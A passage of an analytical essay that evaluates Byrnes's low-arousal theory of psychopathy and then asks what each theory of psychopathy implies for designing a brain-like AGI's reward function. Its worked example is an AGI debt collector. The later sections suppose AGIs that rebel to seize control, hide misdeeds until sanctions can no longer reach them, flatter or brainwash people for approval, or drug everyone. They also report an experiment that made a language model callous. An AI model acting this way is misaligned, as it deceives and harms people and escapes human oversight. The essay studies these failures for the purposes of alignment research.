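The other quantity is her momentary arousal, which jumps for a fraction of a second when she notices someone. It reflects how much seems to be at stake, and it multiplies the reward or punishment. For example, a man may feel equally friendly toward his neighbor and his boss, but his boss's moods affect him more. Momentary arousal differs from general alertness, which might be high all morning and low all afternoon.

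### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's effects by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself.

| | Not thinking about me | Thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

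Sympathy Reward makes the girl want her brother to be happy, even when he is away and she can only imagine how he feels. It does not always make people kind, because instead of helping him, she could escape the unpleasant feeling of imagining him unhappy by thinking about something else, deciding that he is an enemy, or persuading herself that he is fine. Blair's mechanism doesn't rule out these escapes either. Byrnes partly explains why she might still be kind with Approval Reward, which makes her enjoy seeing herself as compassionate because other people would admire her for it.

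The same circuit also produces Approval Reward. A person's arousal jumps when someone looks her in the eye or says hello, and at that moment the other person is almost certainly thinking about her. The circuit therefore responds especially often to other people's feelings about her, and she learns to want those feelings to be good. Byrnes traces several motives to this reward, including the desire for credit, the fear of blame, the wish for admiration and much of people's readiness to follow rules. The reward can also work when nobody is watching, as when a man alone in a shop leaves a pen on the counter because he briefly pictures how a friend would look at him if he took it.

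### Multiplying by arousal

In 2025 Byrnes proposed that low physiological arousal is the root cause of sociopathy. On his theory, sympathy and the desire for approval come from the same circuit, and arousal multiplies everything that circuit produces, so low arousal weakens both. He thinks arousal does not multiply hunger or most other innate drives, so they keep their full strength. He treats the circuit as essential to concern for others, but thinks it has little effect without enough arousal.

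Byrnes gives no numbers, so the following example is only an interpretation of what he wrote. Suppose a seventh boy, Finn, is like the girl except that noticing another person arouses him only a fifth as much. Each of them wants the last slice of cake, but taking it would make their brother cry and disappoint their mother.

| Consequence of taking the cake | The girl (arousal = 1) | Finn (arousal = 0.2) |
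|---|---|---|
| Eating it | +5 | +5 |
| Brother's distress | −10 | −2 |
| Mother's disappointment | −4 | −0.8 |
| Total | −9 | +2.2 |

The girl leaves the cake and Finn eats it. He differs from Tom, who barely minds crying but might still care what his mother thinks.

The result depends on the cake keeping its full value. In his 2024 sketch, Byrnes considered the simpler possibility that arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse. Finn's cake would then be worth only 1, his total would be −1.8, and he would leave the cake alone. Low arousal would make his life duller without making him selfish. Byrnes's explanation therefore requires arousal to affect social rewards much more than other rewards, and he has no direct evidence that it does.

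The circuit also implies that low-arousal people should enjoy their enemies' suffering less than most people do. If the girl's worst enemy were in pain, she might get a reward of 10 from it, but Finn would get only 2. However, callous people in Foulkes's surveys reported enjoying cruelty more than others did. Byrnes has suggested that some of them hurt people to relieve boredom, which could explain this finding without the circuit.

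### The appeal to pity and the missing anchor

Byrnes supports his proposal with the psychologist Martha Stout's view that frequent appeals to pity are a warning sign of sociopathy. Playing the victim may win help, but it makes people look weak or pathetic, which most people dislike. Byrnes argues that someone with little Approval Reward doesn't mind looking that way and so can use pity whenever it works.

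Byrnes also thinks most people turn their attention thousands of times a day to how others see them, because each time brings a little approval. Over the years, this habit gives them a stable sense of self. Someone who gets nothing from the habit might never form one.

He cites an attorney who writes as M.E. Thomas and was diagnosed with psychopathy in 2010. In the podcast interview *A conversation with a sociopath* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), she compares other people's sense of self to an anchor and says she has none. She also says she doesn't feel guilty about lying because she has never thought of herself as honest.

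This evidence is anecdotal. Stout's warning sign comes from clinical experience, and many people who are neither callous nor calm also appeal to pity when desperate. Thomas is one person, and she explains herself differently. She believes that her father disrupted the development of her sense of self by treating her as an extension of himself, and that she feels no guilt because she has no self-image to betray. Byrnes would say that weak Approval Reward caused both the disrupted sense of self and the lack of guilt. An interview cannot show which explanation is right.

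### Resting arousal

The physiological evidence is better, but much of it comes from people at rest, whereas Byrnes's theory concerns a brief jump in arousal when a person notices someone else.

*Born this way* summarizes two meta-analyses. Portnoy and Farrington pooled 114 studies and found that antisocial behavior goes with a low resting heart rate, regardless of age or sex. But the results differed significantly depending on whether researchers measured offending, violence, aggression or psychopathy. Lorber pooled 95 studies and found that psychopathy goes with low skin conductance, both at rest and during tasks, and with smaller changes in skin conductance.

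In a newer meta-analysis, *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression* (2022), de Looff, Cornet and colleagues conclude that resting heart rate is still the best-replicated biological correlate of antisocial behavior. That category includes physical aggression, conduct disorder and antisocial personality disorder as well as psychopathy, so a low resting heart rate may be more closely linked to fighting than to a lack of remorse.

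*No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* reports resting measurements from 112 young adults with multiple problems. Callous-unemotional traits, analyzed separately, had almost no relation to heart rate (β = −0.01) or skin conductance (β = 0.01). Across four bodily measures, the data were roughly 10 to 22 times as likely if psychopathic traits and aggression had no effect as if they did. The sample was small and unusual, but the results don't support the idea that callous people have lower arousal at rest.

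Byrnes can accept this, because his theory does not require it. *Born this way* also describes Yildirim and Derksen's proposal that psychopathic people have normal arousal at rest but weak arousal during stressful, frightening or unpleasant social experiences. This proposal is much closer to what his theory requires.

### Reactions to people

In a study the same review cites, Raine and colleagues found reduced skin conductance and heart rate in antisocial people during a stressful social task. But the unconvicted psychopathic men in Ishikawa's study had an unusually strong heart-rate response to stress, which is hard to explain if low arousal is the root cause of their callousness.

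Heart rate and skin conductance are also poor measures of a jump in arousal that lasts a fraction of a second. Byrnes believes the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 cells in the brainstem, controls arousal. Its activity can rise and fall within half a second, but pupil size follows such changes on a scale of about a second, and skin conductance is slower still.

Gray, McKinnon and Snowden (2022), in *A reduction in the pupil's response to affective sounds in psychopathy*, measured the pupils of 120 healthy young men while they listened to neutral sounds such as rain, negative ones such as a scream, and positive ones such as laughter. Both kinds of emotional sound widened pupils more than the neutral sounds did. The negative sounds widened pupils less in men who rated themselves as more callous.

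This is some of the most relevant evidence for Byrnes's theory, because a scream comes from a person and the effect was linked to callousness. But a scream can also signal that the listener is in danger, so a man might react weakly because he is fearless. Byrnes's theory also predicts that laughter arouses callous people less. Callous boys' weak response to laughter fits that prediction, although O'Nions and colleagues measured brain activity and the urge to join in, not arousal.

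In *As Far as the Eye Can See*, Burley, Gray and Snowden (2017) describe earlier research on both offenders and the general public as inconsistent about whether psychopathic people have weak physical responses to emotional pictures and sounds.

Pupil size may also be an incomplete measure of social arousal. According to *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy*, pupils widen most for things that would demand immediate action in real life, such as threats, sex and violence. They widen less for pictures of babies and cute animals than people's ratings would suggest. Most people care a great deal about babies, so if pupil size does fully measure social arousal, concern depends on arousal less than Byrnes supposes.

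### Calm in general or calm about people

If callous people react weakly to everything, including shocks and loud noises, then the link Kozhuharova and colleagues found between Factor 1 scores and weak responses to threat would support Byrnes's theory as well as Lykken's. But Byrnes's theory would also share the main problem with Lykken's, which is that bold people generally have ordinary empathy. If calm nerves reduced sympathy, lifeguards who stay calm in heavy surf should care less than other people whether a swimmer drowns.

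Byrnes could say instead that callous people's arousal is low only when they notice other people. This would allow for kind lifeguards, and he already accepts that treating arousal as a single quantity is an oversimplification. But it nearly restates the problem, because in his account arousal reflects how important another person seems. If the debtor had never mattered to Martin, the sight of him would not have been arousing, and Martin's low arousal would result from his indifference. To argue that low arousal caused the indifference, Byrnes would have to show that Martin's arousal was weak before he learned who mattered to him.

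### Callous people who want admiration

If low arousal weakens Approval Reward, callous people should care little about admiration, but Mahadevan and Jordan found that people with stronger psychopathic traits wanted status more than others did. Byrnes has two replies. He thinks people seek dominance because of a separate drive to feel feared, which may be strong in some sociopaths. He also accepts that a person may seek admiration only for what it brings, such as money or trust.

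The first reply does not fit that survey, which asked about admiration rather than fear. It also conflicts with Byrnes's own sketch, in which the drive to feel feared works much like the other social drives. The brain detects that someone seems frightened or submissive, and arousal determines how rewarding this is. Low arousal should therefore weaken the desire to dominate as well as sympathy, unless he changes that part of the circuit.

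A footnote to the sketch suggests a better answer. A woman might hardly react to a voice across the room but react when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit would then be active mainly when other people are thinking about her, so she would learn to want their approval more than their happiness. Byrnes predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion. He has not checked this and does not consider it a strong prediction. Levenson found that thrill-seeking was unrelated to the callous, manipulative pattern, which does not support the prediction.

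This answer could explain a vain and callous man, but it makes the theory harder to test, because low arousal could now produce either someone who lacks both sympathy and the desire for approval or someone who lacks sympathy but still cares a good deal about approval. Byrnes would have to specify in advance how low arousal must be before the desire for approval disappears too.

### Anger instead of calm

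Byrnes tentatively divides people with an antisocial diagnosis into a group with constitutionally low arousal, to whom he applies the theory, and a group with something closer to an anger disorder. Adam, who came to expect attack from everyone, might belong to the second group. The circuit could produce his callousness even with normal arousal. If his brain had come to treat nearly everyone as an enemy, the multiplier would be 1 but the sign would be reversed, so his brother's distress would feel like +10 instead of −10.

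The division keeps hot-tempered psychopaths from counting against the theory, but it also reduces how much the theory explains, because they outnumbered the calm ones among the prisoners in Hicks's study. The two groups may also overlap. Thomas, whom Byrnes cites for her missing anchor, told Clearer Thinking about an episode of what she calls "gray rage". A subway worker had scolded her for walking down a broken escalator, and she followed him through the station imagining that she would choke him. When she lost him in the crowd, she was so exhausted that she had to rest. As Byrnes would expect, she felt no shame at the scolding, but her arousal was clearly not low.

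### Cells that no one has identified

No one has identified the groups of neurons that would make up the circuit. Byrnes guesses that the friend-or-enemy setting and the signal for thinking of a person are both in the hypothalamus, probably toward the middle. He pictures the setting as two groups of cells that inhibit each other, much as cells for hunger and fullness do. He suggests finding the signal by locating the brainstem cells that detect faces and tracing their output.

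Animal studies give the theory a little support. Rats will release another rat from a restraint, but only if they feel friendly toward it, as the friend-or-enemy setting would predict. Byrnes concedes that they might simply find certain squeaks rewarding, which would not require them to register what the other rat feels. He calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and the revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch.

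Psychologists could test the arousal multiplier before anyone finds the cells. They could measure young children's pupils when a friendly adult turns to look at them and when a toy makes an unexpected noise. A year later, they could observe how the same children react to another child's tears and to praise. Byrnes's theory would gain support if a weak response to the adult predicted indifference to both tears and praise, even among children who had reacted normally to the toy. If it predicted indifference to tears but not to praise, low arousal could not be the common cause he proposes.

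## What each account implies for the reward function of a brain-like AGI

Suppose a team has built a brain-like AGI that reasons well, lies whenever lying is useful, and is indifferent to the people it affects. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that the programmers notice the problem and ask him what reward function to write instead. Under each theory of psychopathy, callous people lack something that programmers could try to supply through the reward function.

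To compare the theories, suppose a brain-like AGI has a job similar to Martin's. It runs a debt-collection company, earns reward for the money it recovers, and finds that families pay quickly if it shuts off their heating in January. The table shows what each theory would add to the AGI's reward function and how that addition could fail. Only Byrnes developed his theory with AI in mind, so the other rows are interpretations.

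| Account | What the programmers would add | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low fear | A penalty for acts that bring sanctions | Sanctions can no longer reach the system |
| Violence inhibition | A penalty for other people's distress | The system avoids seeing the distress, or drugs people so that they feel none |
| Integrated emotion systems | Learning that ties harm to the act that caused it | The lesson comes too late or attaches to the wrong thing |
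| Response modulation | Compulsory attention to everyone affected | Attention alone gives no reason to spare anyone |
| Reward hypersensitivity | Limits on rewards that compete with concern | Limits cannot create concern |
| Weak affiliation | A reward for friendly contact | The system has no reason to spare people it never meets |
| Low arousal | Strong rewards for other people's happiness and approval | Flattery and deception can also win approval |
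| Secondary psychopathy | Protection of concern during training | Concern that never changes may stop fitting the world |

### Sanctions and distress

Lykken's theory implies that the reward function should make sanctions painful for the collector. A fine or a threat of shutdown would produce a large negative reward, and the collector would learn to avoid acts like the one it had just committed. For a while it would avoid them even when nobody was watching, because a learned dislike of breaking rules can survive the knowledge that nobody will find out. Similarly, Byrnes (2025) points out in *Social drives 2* that a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious despite knowing that the spider can't get out.

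But the dislike would fade with each unpunished offense. If the collector learned as fast as the girl who hit her brother, its dislike would shrink from −10 to −1.7 after five such offenses. A more capable system could hide more of what it did, and a powerful enough one would have nobody left to punish it. Byrnes says that a ruthless AGI afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

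William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed making AIs averse to risk in general, so that they prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. In the discussion below Byrnes's notes, a defender of this idea argued that such an AI could safely help people guard against more dangerous AIs, because it would prefer a nearly certain way to remove much of the danger to a gamble on removing all of it. Byrnes replied with a case in which the AI can either rebel, with a 50% chance of taking control and stopping a hostile rival, or give people honest advice, which stops the rival only if they follow it. Under either option, the rival destroys the AI if it isn't stopped. Unless people are more likely than not to follow the advice, rebelling is at least as safe and gains the AI more, so even a very cautious AI should prefer it. The result would change if people could offer the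 nearly certain option the defender had in mind.

Blair's first theory suggests penalizing the system for others' distress, whether or not anyone catches it. The collector would mind a shivering family even if no court ever heard about them. But if the penalty covers only the distress it notices, the collector also gains by not noticing, so it could close the complaints line and continue as before.

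A larger penalty for other people's distress might make this worse. In a reply to a reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares such distress to trash in a park. Someone bothered by one piece of litter may pick it up, but someone who finds a stinking heap will probably go to another part of the park. Suppose helping a person carries a penalty of 2 for the effort plus half the penalty for their distress, while shutting them out always carries a penalty of 6. If the distress penalty is 2, putting up with it gives the lowest total. If it is 6, helping is best, with a total of 5. If it is 10, helping totals 7, so shutting the person out is better.

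The numbers are only illustrative, but the reader described something similar in herself. Her girlfriend's misery occasionally makes her feel awful, yet the feeling never becomes an urge to help and often turns into anger. Programmers who wanted a kinder collector could therefore overshoot. They would also have to make helping easy or stop the system from shutting people out.

### Modeling people and caring about them

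Under Newman's theory, the collector should attend to the family whether or not doing so serves its goal. Cameron Berg made a similar proposal in a 2022 LessWrong essay on the computational signatures of psychopathy. He wanted AI systems to take other people's perspectives automatically and to be able to learn from punishment. He drew the first requirement from Drayton's experiment with dots on a wall and the second from Blair's game with eight numbers.

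To meet the first requirement, programmers train a model to predict what people in general and specific individuals value. Before choosing an action, the AI uses the model to predict how each option would affect others, and it takes those predictions into account. The programmers also make sure the AI cannot skip this step, because psychopathic people seem to consider others only when it suits them.

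The collector would then have to picture the cold family before it touched their heating. What it did next would depend on a weight that Berg's steps leave open:

V = G + wH

In the formula V = G + wH, G is what the collector expects to gain, H is the predicted change in the family's welfare, and w is how much that change matters to the collector. Suppose G is 10 and H is −20. If w is 1, V is −10 and the collector leaves the heating on. If w is 0, V is +10 and the collector shuts it off, however vividly it pictures the family. If w is −1, V is +30, and the collector would shut off the heating even if it gained nothing.

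Automatic perspective-taking makes H accurate and forces the system to calculate it, but Martin's problem seems to be w. Berg gives the example of someone who doesn't tell another person that he said something stupid, because hearing it would make him sad. This example works only because making people sad already counts as bad for the speaker. A model of other minds can provide selfish reasons for tact, since angry customers may sue, but it provides equally good reasons for manipulation.

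In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) split the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, into separate features and amplified those linked to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. In scenarios designed to be new to it, the model became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous (d = 10.62), but its cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what people think and feel, stayed intact.

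An effect of more than ten standard deviations would be implausibly large in a study of people. It may be so large here because one model's answers vary much less than different people's do. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about psychopaths, so the model may have been reproducing a familiar character. Even so, its ability to model minds did not prevent it from becoming unkind.

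The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, is more hopeful about the role of modeling. He agrees that an AI can know what "helpfulness" means without being moved by it. But today's AIs learn such concepts early, from human text, and he thinks this makes their motives more likely to be organized around them. Natural selection lacked this advantage in shaping human motives, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness around which their motives could be organized. On this view, training can make use of an AI's understanding of people, but it must still supply the motivation.

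Berg's second requirement, learning from punishment, has the same gap. He expects that AI systems with many goals and long lives may develop partly separate machinery for seeking rewards and avoiding harm, much like Gray's two systems. He wants designers to make sure that both learn well. But a collector that learned very well from fines would only get better at avoiding fines. For it to learn to avoid the family's suffering, that suffering must also punish it.

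The proposal's psychological basis is also weaker than Berg assumed. He attributed poor learning from punishment mainly to the antisocial side of psychopathy (Factor 2). In the studies that Kozhuharova and colleagues pooled, however, weak responses to threat were associated with Factor 1 and had almost no relation to Factor 2. Responding to a threat differs from learning from a loss, but the finding makes it hard to assign perspective-taking to one side of psychopathy and learning from punishment to the other.

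Blair's second theory adds that the penalty has to be linked to the act that caused the harm. If the collector shuts off the heating on Monday and opens the family's complaint on Friday, it might learn to dislike opening complaints. It also can't learn entirely by harming people, as the girl did when she hit her brother twice before she stopped. Programmers would have to train it on simulated cases or records of harm done by others, and hope that it applied what it learned to real families.

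### Limits on reward and the protection of concern

A limit on competing rewards is easy to code but hard to set. Suppose the collector can earn no more than 5 from any single debt, while a freezing family counts as −10. The collector would spare the family if it could gain only that family's debt. But Martin broke one man's arm so that other debtors would hear of it, and one cold house might similarly frighten a hundred other families into paying. The collector would then gain 500 for a loss of 10. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover the collector's total reward, but it might then reach the limit early in the day and have no reason to keep working, which a company might not want. If the family's distress didn't count at all, even a limit of 1 would leave the collector with enough reason to let the family freeze.

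Secondary psychopathy suggests a different danger, because Adam began with ordinary concern for others and lost the use of it. A brain-like AGI could have similar early experiences if its testers spent months deceiving and threatening it. With Byrnes's circuit, the AGI might come to treat people as enemies, and their distress would then start to feel good to it. Programmers could prevent this by locking the friend-or-enemy setting to "friend".

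However, they could not protect concern just by freezing it. Byrnes describes a dilemma about the labels that teach a system what is good or bad. If the labels keep coming, the system will eventually meet situations, perhaps created by new technology, where they no longer match what people intended. But if they stop, the system's picture of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to.

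Byrnes finds a similar problem with values. Locking in a hatred of torture rules out some moral growth and may make the system brittle, but without it programmers can't predict what the system will want after it has learned a great deal more. He is uncomfortable with all these options but leans toward continued learning without locked-in values, mostly because human societies already live that way, though this is a weaker reason for a machine that could change much faster than a society.

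### Sympathy held in check by approval

Byrnes's own proposal starts from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He does not think sympathy alone is enough, because a system that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce displeasure would pursue that goal as ruthlessly as any other. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel bliss. The collector would begin by forgiving debts, which would look like a great success, and then drug the debtors whether or not they wanted it, because it would care only about how they felt.

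Approval Reward is supposed to supply the missing restraint. Most people would be appalled if a machine drugged them, so an AGI that wanted their good opinion would have a reason not to do it. Byrnes argues that this reward also leads people to take pride in being honest and to respect others' preferences.

But in *Social drives 2*, Byrnes also blames approval reward for flattery, sugar-coated news and people pretending not to have noticed a problem. An AGI that ruthlessly pursued people's immediate approval would tell them what they wanted to hear. If it pursued their eventual approval instead, it would have a reason to take over and brainwash them. The plan therefore depends on the AGI wanting to be the kind of machine people would approve of more than it wants the approval itself.

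Byrnes describes two ways this kind of pride develops. A man may become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts. Or he may love wine first, come to admire other people who love it, and then enjoy imagining how he would look to them. Byrnes doubts the first way would work for honesty. If the programmers made the AGI want a particular man's approval, it would learn whatever earned that approval, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

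Byrnes prefers the second way, in which the programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the AGI and understanding delightful, and hope that this grew into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed like this, and admits that he may like the idea because it is familiar. He also admits that only someone who knew about humans would suggest such a convoluted design. His favorite plan is to build an AGI of this kind and have it advise people about the dangers of superintelligence. He expects the plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse.

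Byrnes would leave out the rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. An AGI without spite could still stand up to a bully, because it could sympathize with the victims and work out what would stop him. But his circuit relies on one's own feelings to recognize other people's, so a system that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. He considers including a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or filling the gap some other way.

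### Putting the two rewards into code

A reward function that rewards an AGI for someone's happiness has to detect when the AGI is thinking about a happy person. Byrnes considers giving the AGI emotions like ours, so that it could recognize in others what it had felt itself. He currently leans toward letting it watch many videos of people, then searching its learned concepts for the ones that correspond to emotions and labeling them. But nobody has a full account of human emotions to guide the labeling, and the labels could go out of date as the AGI learned more.

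The AGI also has to use these concepts when it deals with people. Byrnes would probably make attention to people slightly rewarding in itself, as he thinks it is for humans. This is milder than the compulsory attention that Newman's theory suggests, and here sympathy would also give the system a reason to act on what it noticed.

Videos could train Sympathy Reward, but not Approval Reward, because the people in them are not reacting to the AGI. Training Approval Reward would require conversations in which someone asked the AGI for help and was pleased or displeased with the answer. The programmers could use software that recognized particular people to choose whose reactions counted. Byrnes notes that parents have no such control over whose approval matters to their teenagers. This control would also mean that a few programmers decided whose opinion a very powerful machine cared about.

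### Who counts, who can object and what lasts

An AGI with both rewards might apply them to the wrong things. People care about their relatives but not about bacteria, and they disagree about flies. Byrnes thinks this range of concern starts with the brain's built-in detectors for other people, and that experience and motivation then widen or narrow it. An AGI with too narrow a range would treat people as most of us treat bacteria, while one with too wide a range might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the AGI to care about people and let animals benefit through people's concern for them.

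Reliably detecting people might not be enough, because an AGI can have a motive to misclassify them. Byrnes believes that people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathize with someone, and that they tend to choose whichever feels better. An AGI debt collector would be under the same pressure if it got more reward by thinking of debtors as account numbers.

People can also harm someone whose humanity they fully recognize. Many researchers think that dehumanization enables violence, but *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) casts doubt on that causal link. In its studies, how strongly people attributed bad character traits to someone predicted punishment. If that holds more widely, the collector could have a perfect detector for human beings and still be cruel to families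 it considered dishonest.

Byrnes presents his second worry, extreme power, as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligence could find lies for which it could hardly imagine getting caught, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that Byrnes hates to be caught lying even by people who wouldn't mind, yet happily annoys people when he is sure he is right. The optimist concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as honest, and adds that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they couldn't brainwash into liking them.

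The pessimist answers that people tend to go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader and one man's introspection are weak evidence, and Lee's power was never absolute. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes how powerful people surround themselves with flunkies, partly because it feels good and partly because admirers want to please them. An AGI that could choose its company could do the same. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme power, but only with the right setup.

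His third worry is that an AGI that wanted people to feel bliss and also respected their norms might gradually change those norms until drugging everyone was acceptable. The optimist replies that a system that truly cared about norms would notice this and object. He adds that very weak sympathy has no effect and unlimited sympathy overrides everything else, so some strength in between should help without taking over.

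That range may not exist for a powerful machine. Suppose keeping a family warm adds 20 units of pleasure, and the collector values what it must give up at 10. It helps only if each unit of pleasure is worth more than 0.5 to it. Suppose also that drugging everyone would add 100,000 units, and the collector's dislike of their disapproval counts for 1,000 against doing so. It would drug everyone if each unit were worth more than 0.01, so any sympathy strong enough to make it warm one house would be more than 50 times what it takes to make it drug everyone. To avoid this, the dislike would have to count for more than 50,000, or the AGI would have to refuse to drug people whatever the benefits.

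### From a missing part to a working machine

All these proposals use what psychopaths lack to work out what a machine should have. Cooperman (2026), in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI*, sums up this approach: "analyze what they lack, and you have the definition of humanity." She was responding to Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a critic of the whole category of psychopathy. If he is right that there is no such condition, there may be no single thing that all people labeled psychopaths lack. But some people are still much more callous than others, and it makes sense to ask why.

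A larger problem is that a missing part shows only what people need in addition to everything else they have. A sailor without vitamin C gets scurvy, but he also needs other nutrients to survive. His scurvy also doesn't show what other animals must eat, since dogs make their own vitamin C.

Martin and a kind neighbor both have bodies that tire and can be hurt, and both grew up slowly among people who could hit back, leave or call the police. Comparing them may show that Martin lacks sympathy, but it can't show how much the neighbor's kindness also depends on what they share. An AGI might have none of those things. This is why Byrnes warns against slavishly copying human instincts into a machine that won't grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed. He adds that human instincts include bloodlust and status-seeking, so even a perfect copy would be a poor model.

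The inference is more reliable for ruling out designs. Martin has normal intelligence, knows the rules and can describe what his victims' families felt, so he is a counterexample to any plan that relies on those abilities to make an AGI care.

Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI needs human-like drives. He accepts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's warning that even slightly wrong long-term goals could be disastrous if a superintelligence pursued them hard enough. This also counts against an imperfect copy of human sympathy. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks such refusals can rest on quite alien motives. Similarly, software that recognizes cats can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no person would make.

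The comparison with image classifiers has limits, because a classifier that mislabels a cat picture does not try to escape, as an AI with alien motives might. Carlsmith accepts that such motives would make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them in machines smarter than we are. His argument also concerns AIs built with current methods, which start from human text. A brain-like AGI might not start from human text, in which case its programmers would have to use the reward function to make it firmly refuse to seize power. A reward function that does this reliably may be as hard to write as one that produces sympathy.

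Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues for giving AIs active prosocial drives, partly because an AI without them might adopt the personality of a sociopath, since hardly any other character in its training data lacks such drives entirely. That argument applies to language models more than to brain-like AGI. Forethought also raises the objection that companies could use these drives to spread their own values and ignore other legitimate ones, which applies to both. A company's idea of kindness could affect everyone who deals with its machines, many more people than Martin's indifference harms.

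Byrnes's practical reason for starting from human drives is that people have long experience of how those drives go wrong. Jealousy among friends, flattery by officials and corruption in rulers suggest failures to test for in an AGI. But people can't make a thousand copies of themselves or rewrite their own consciences, so this experience can't show what an AGI with the same drives would do with those abilities.
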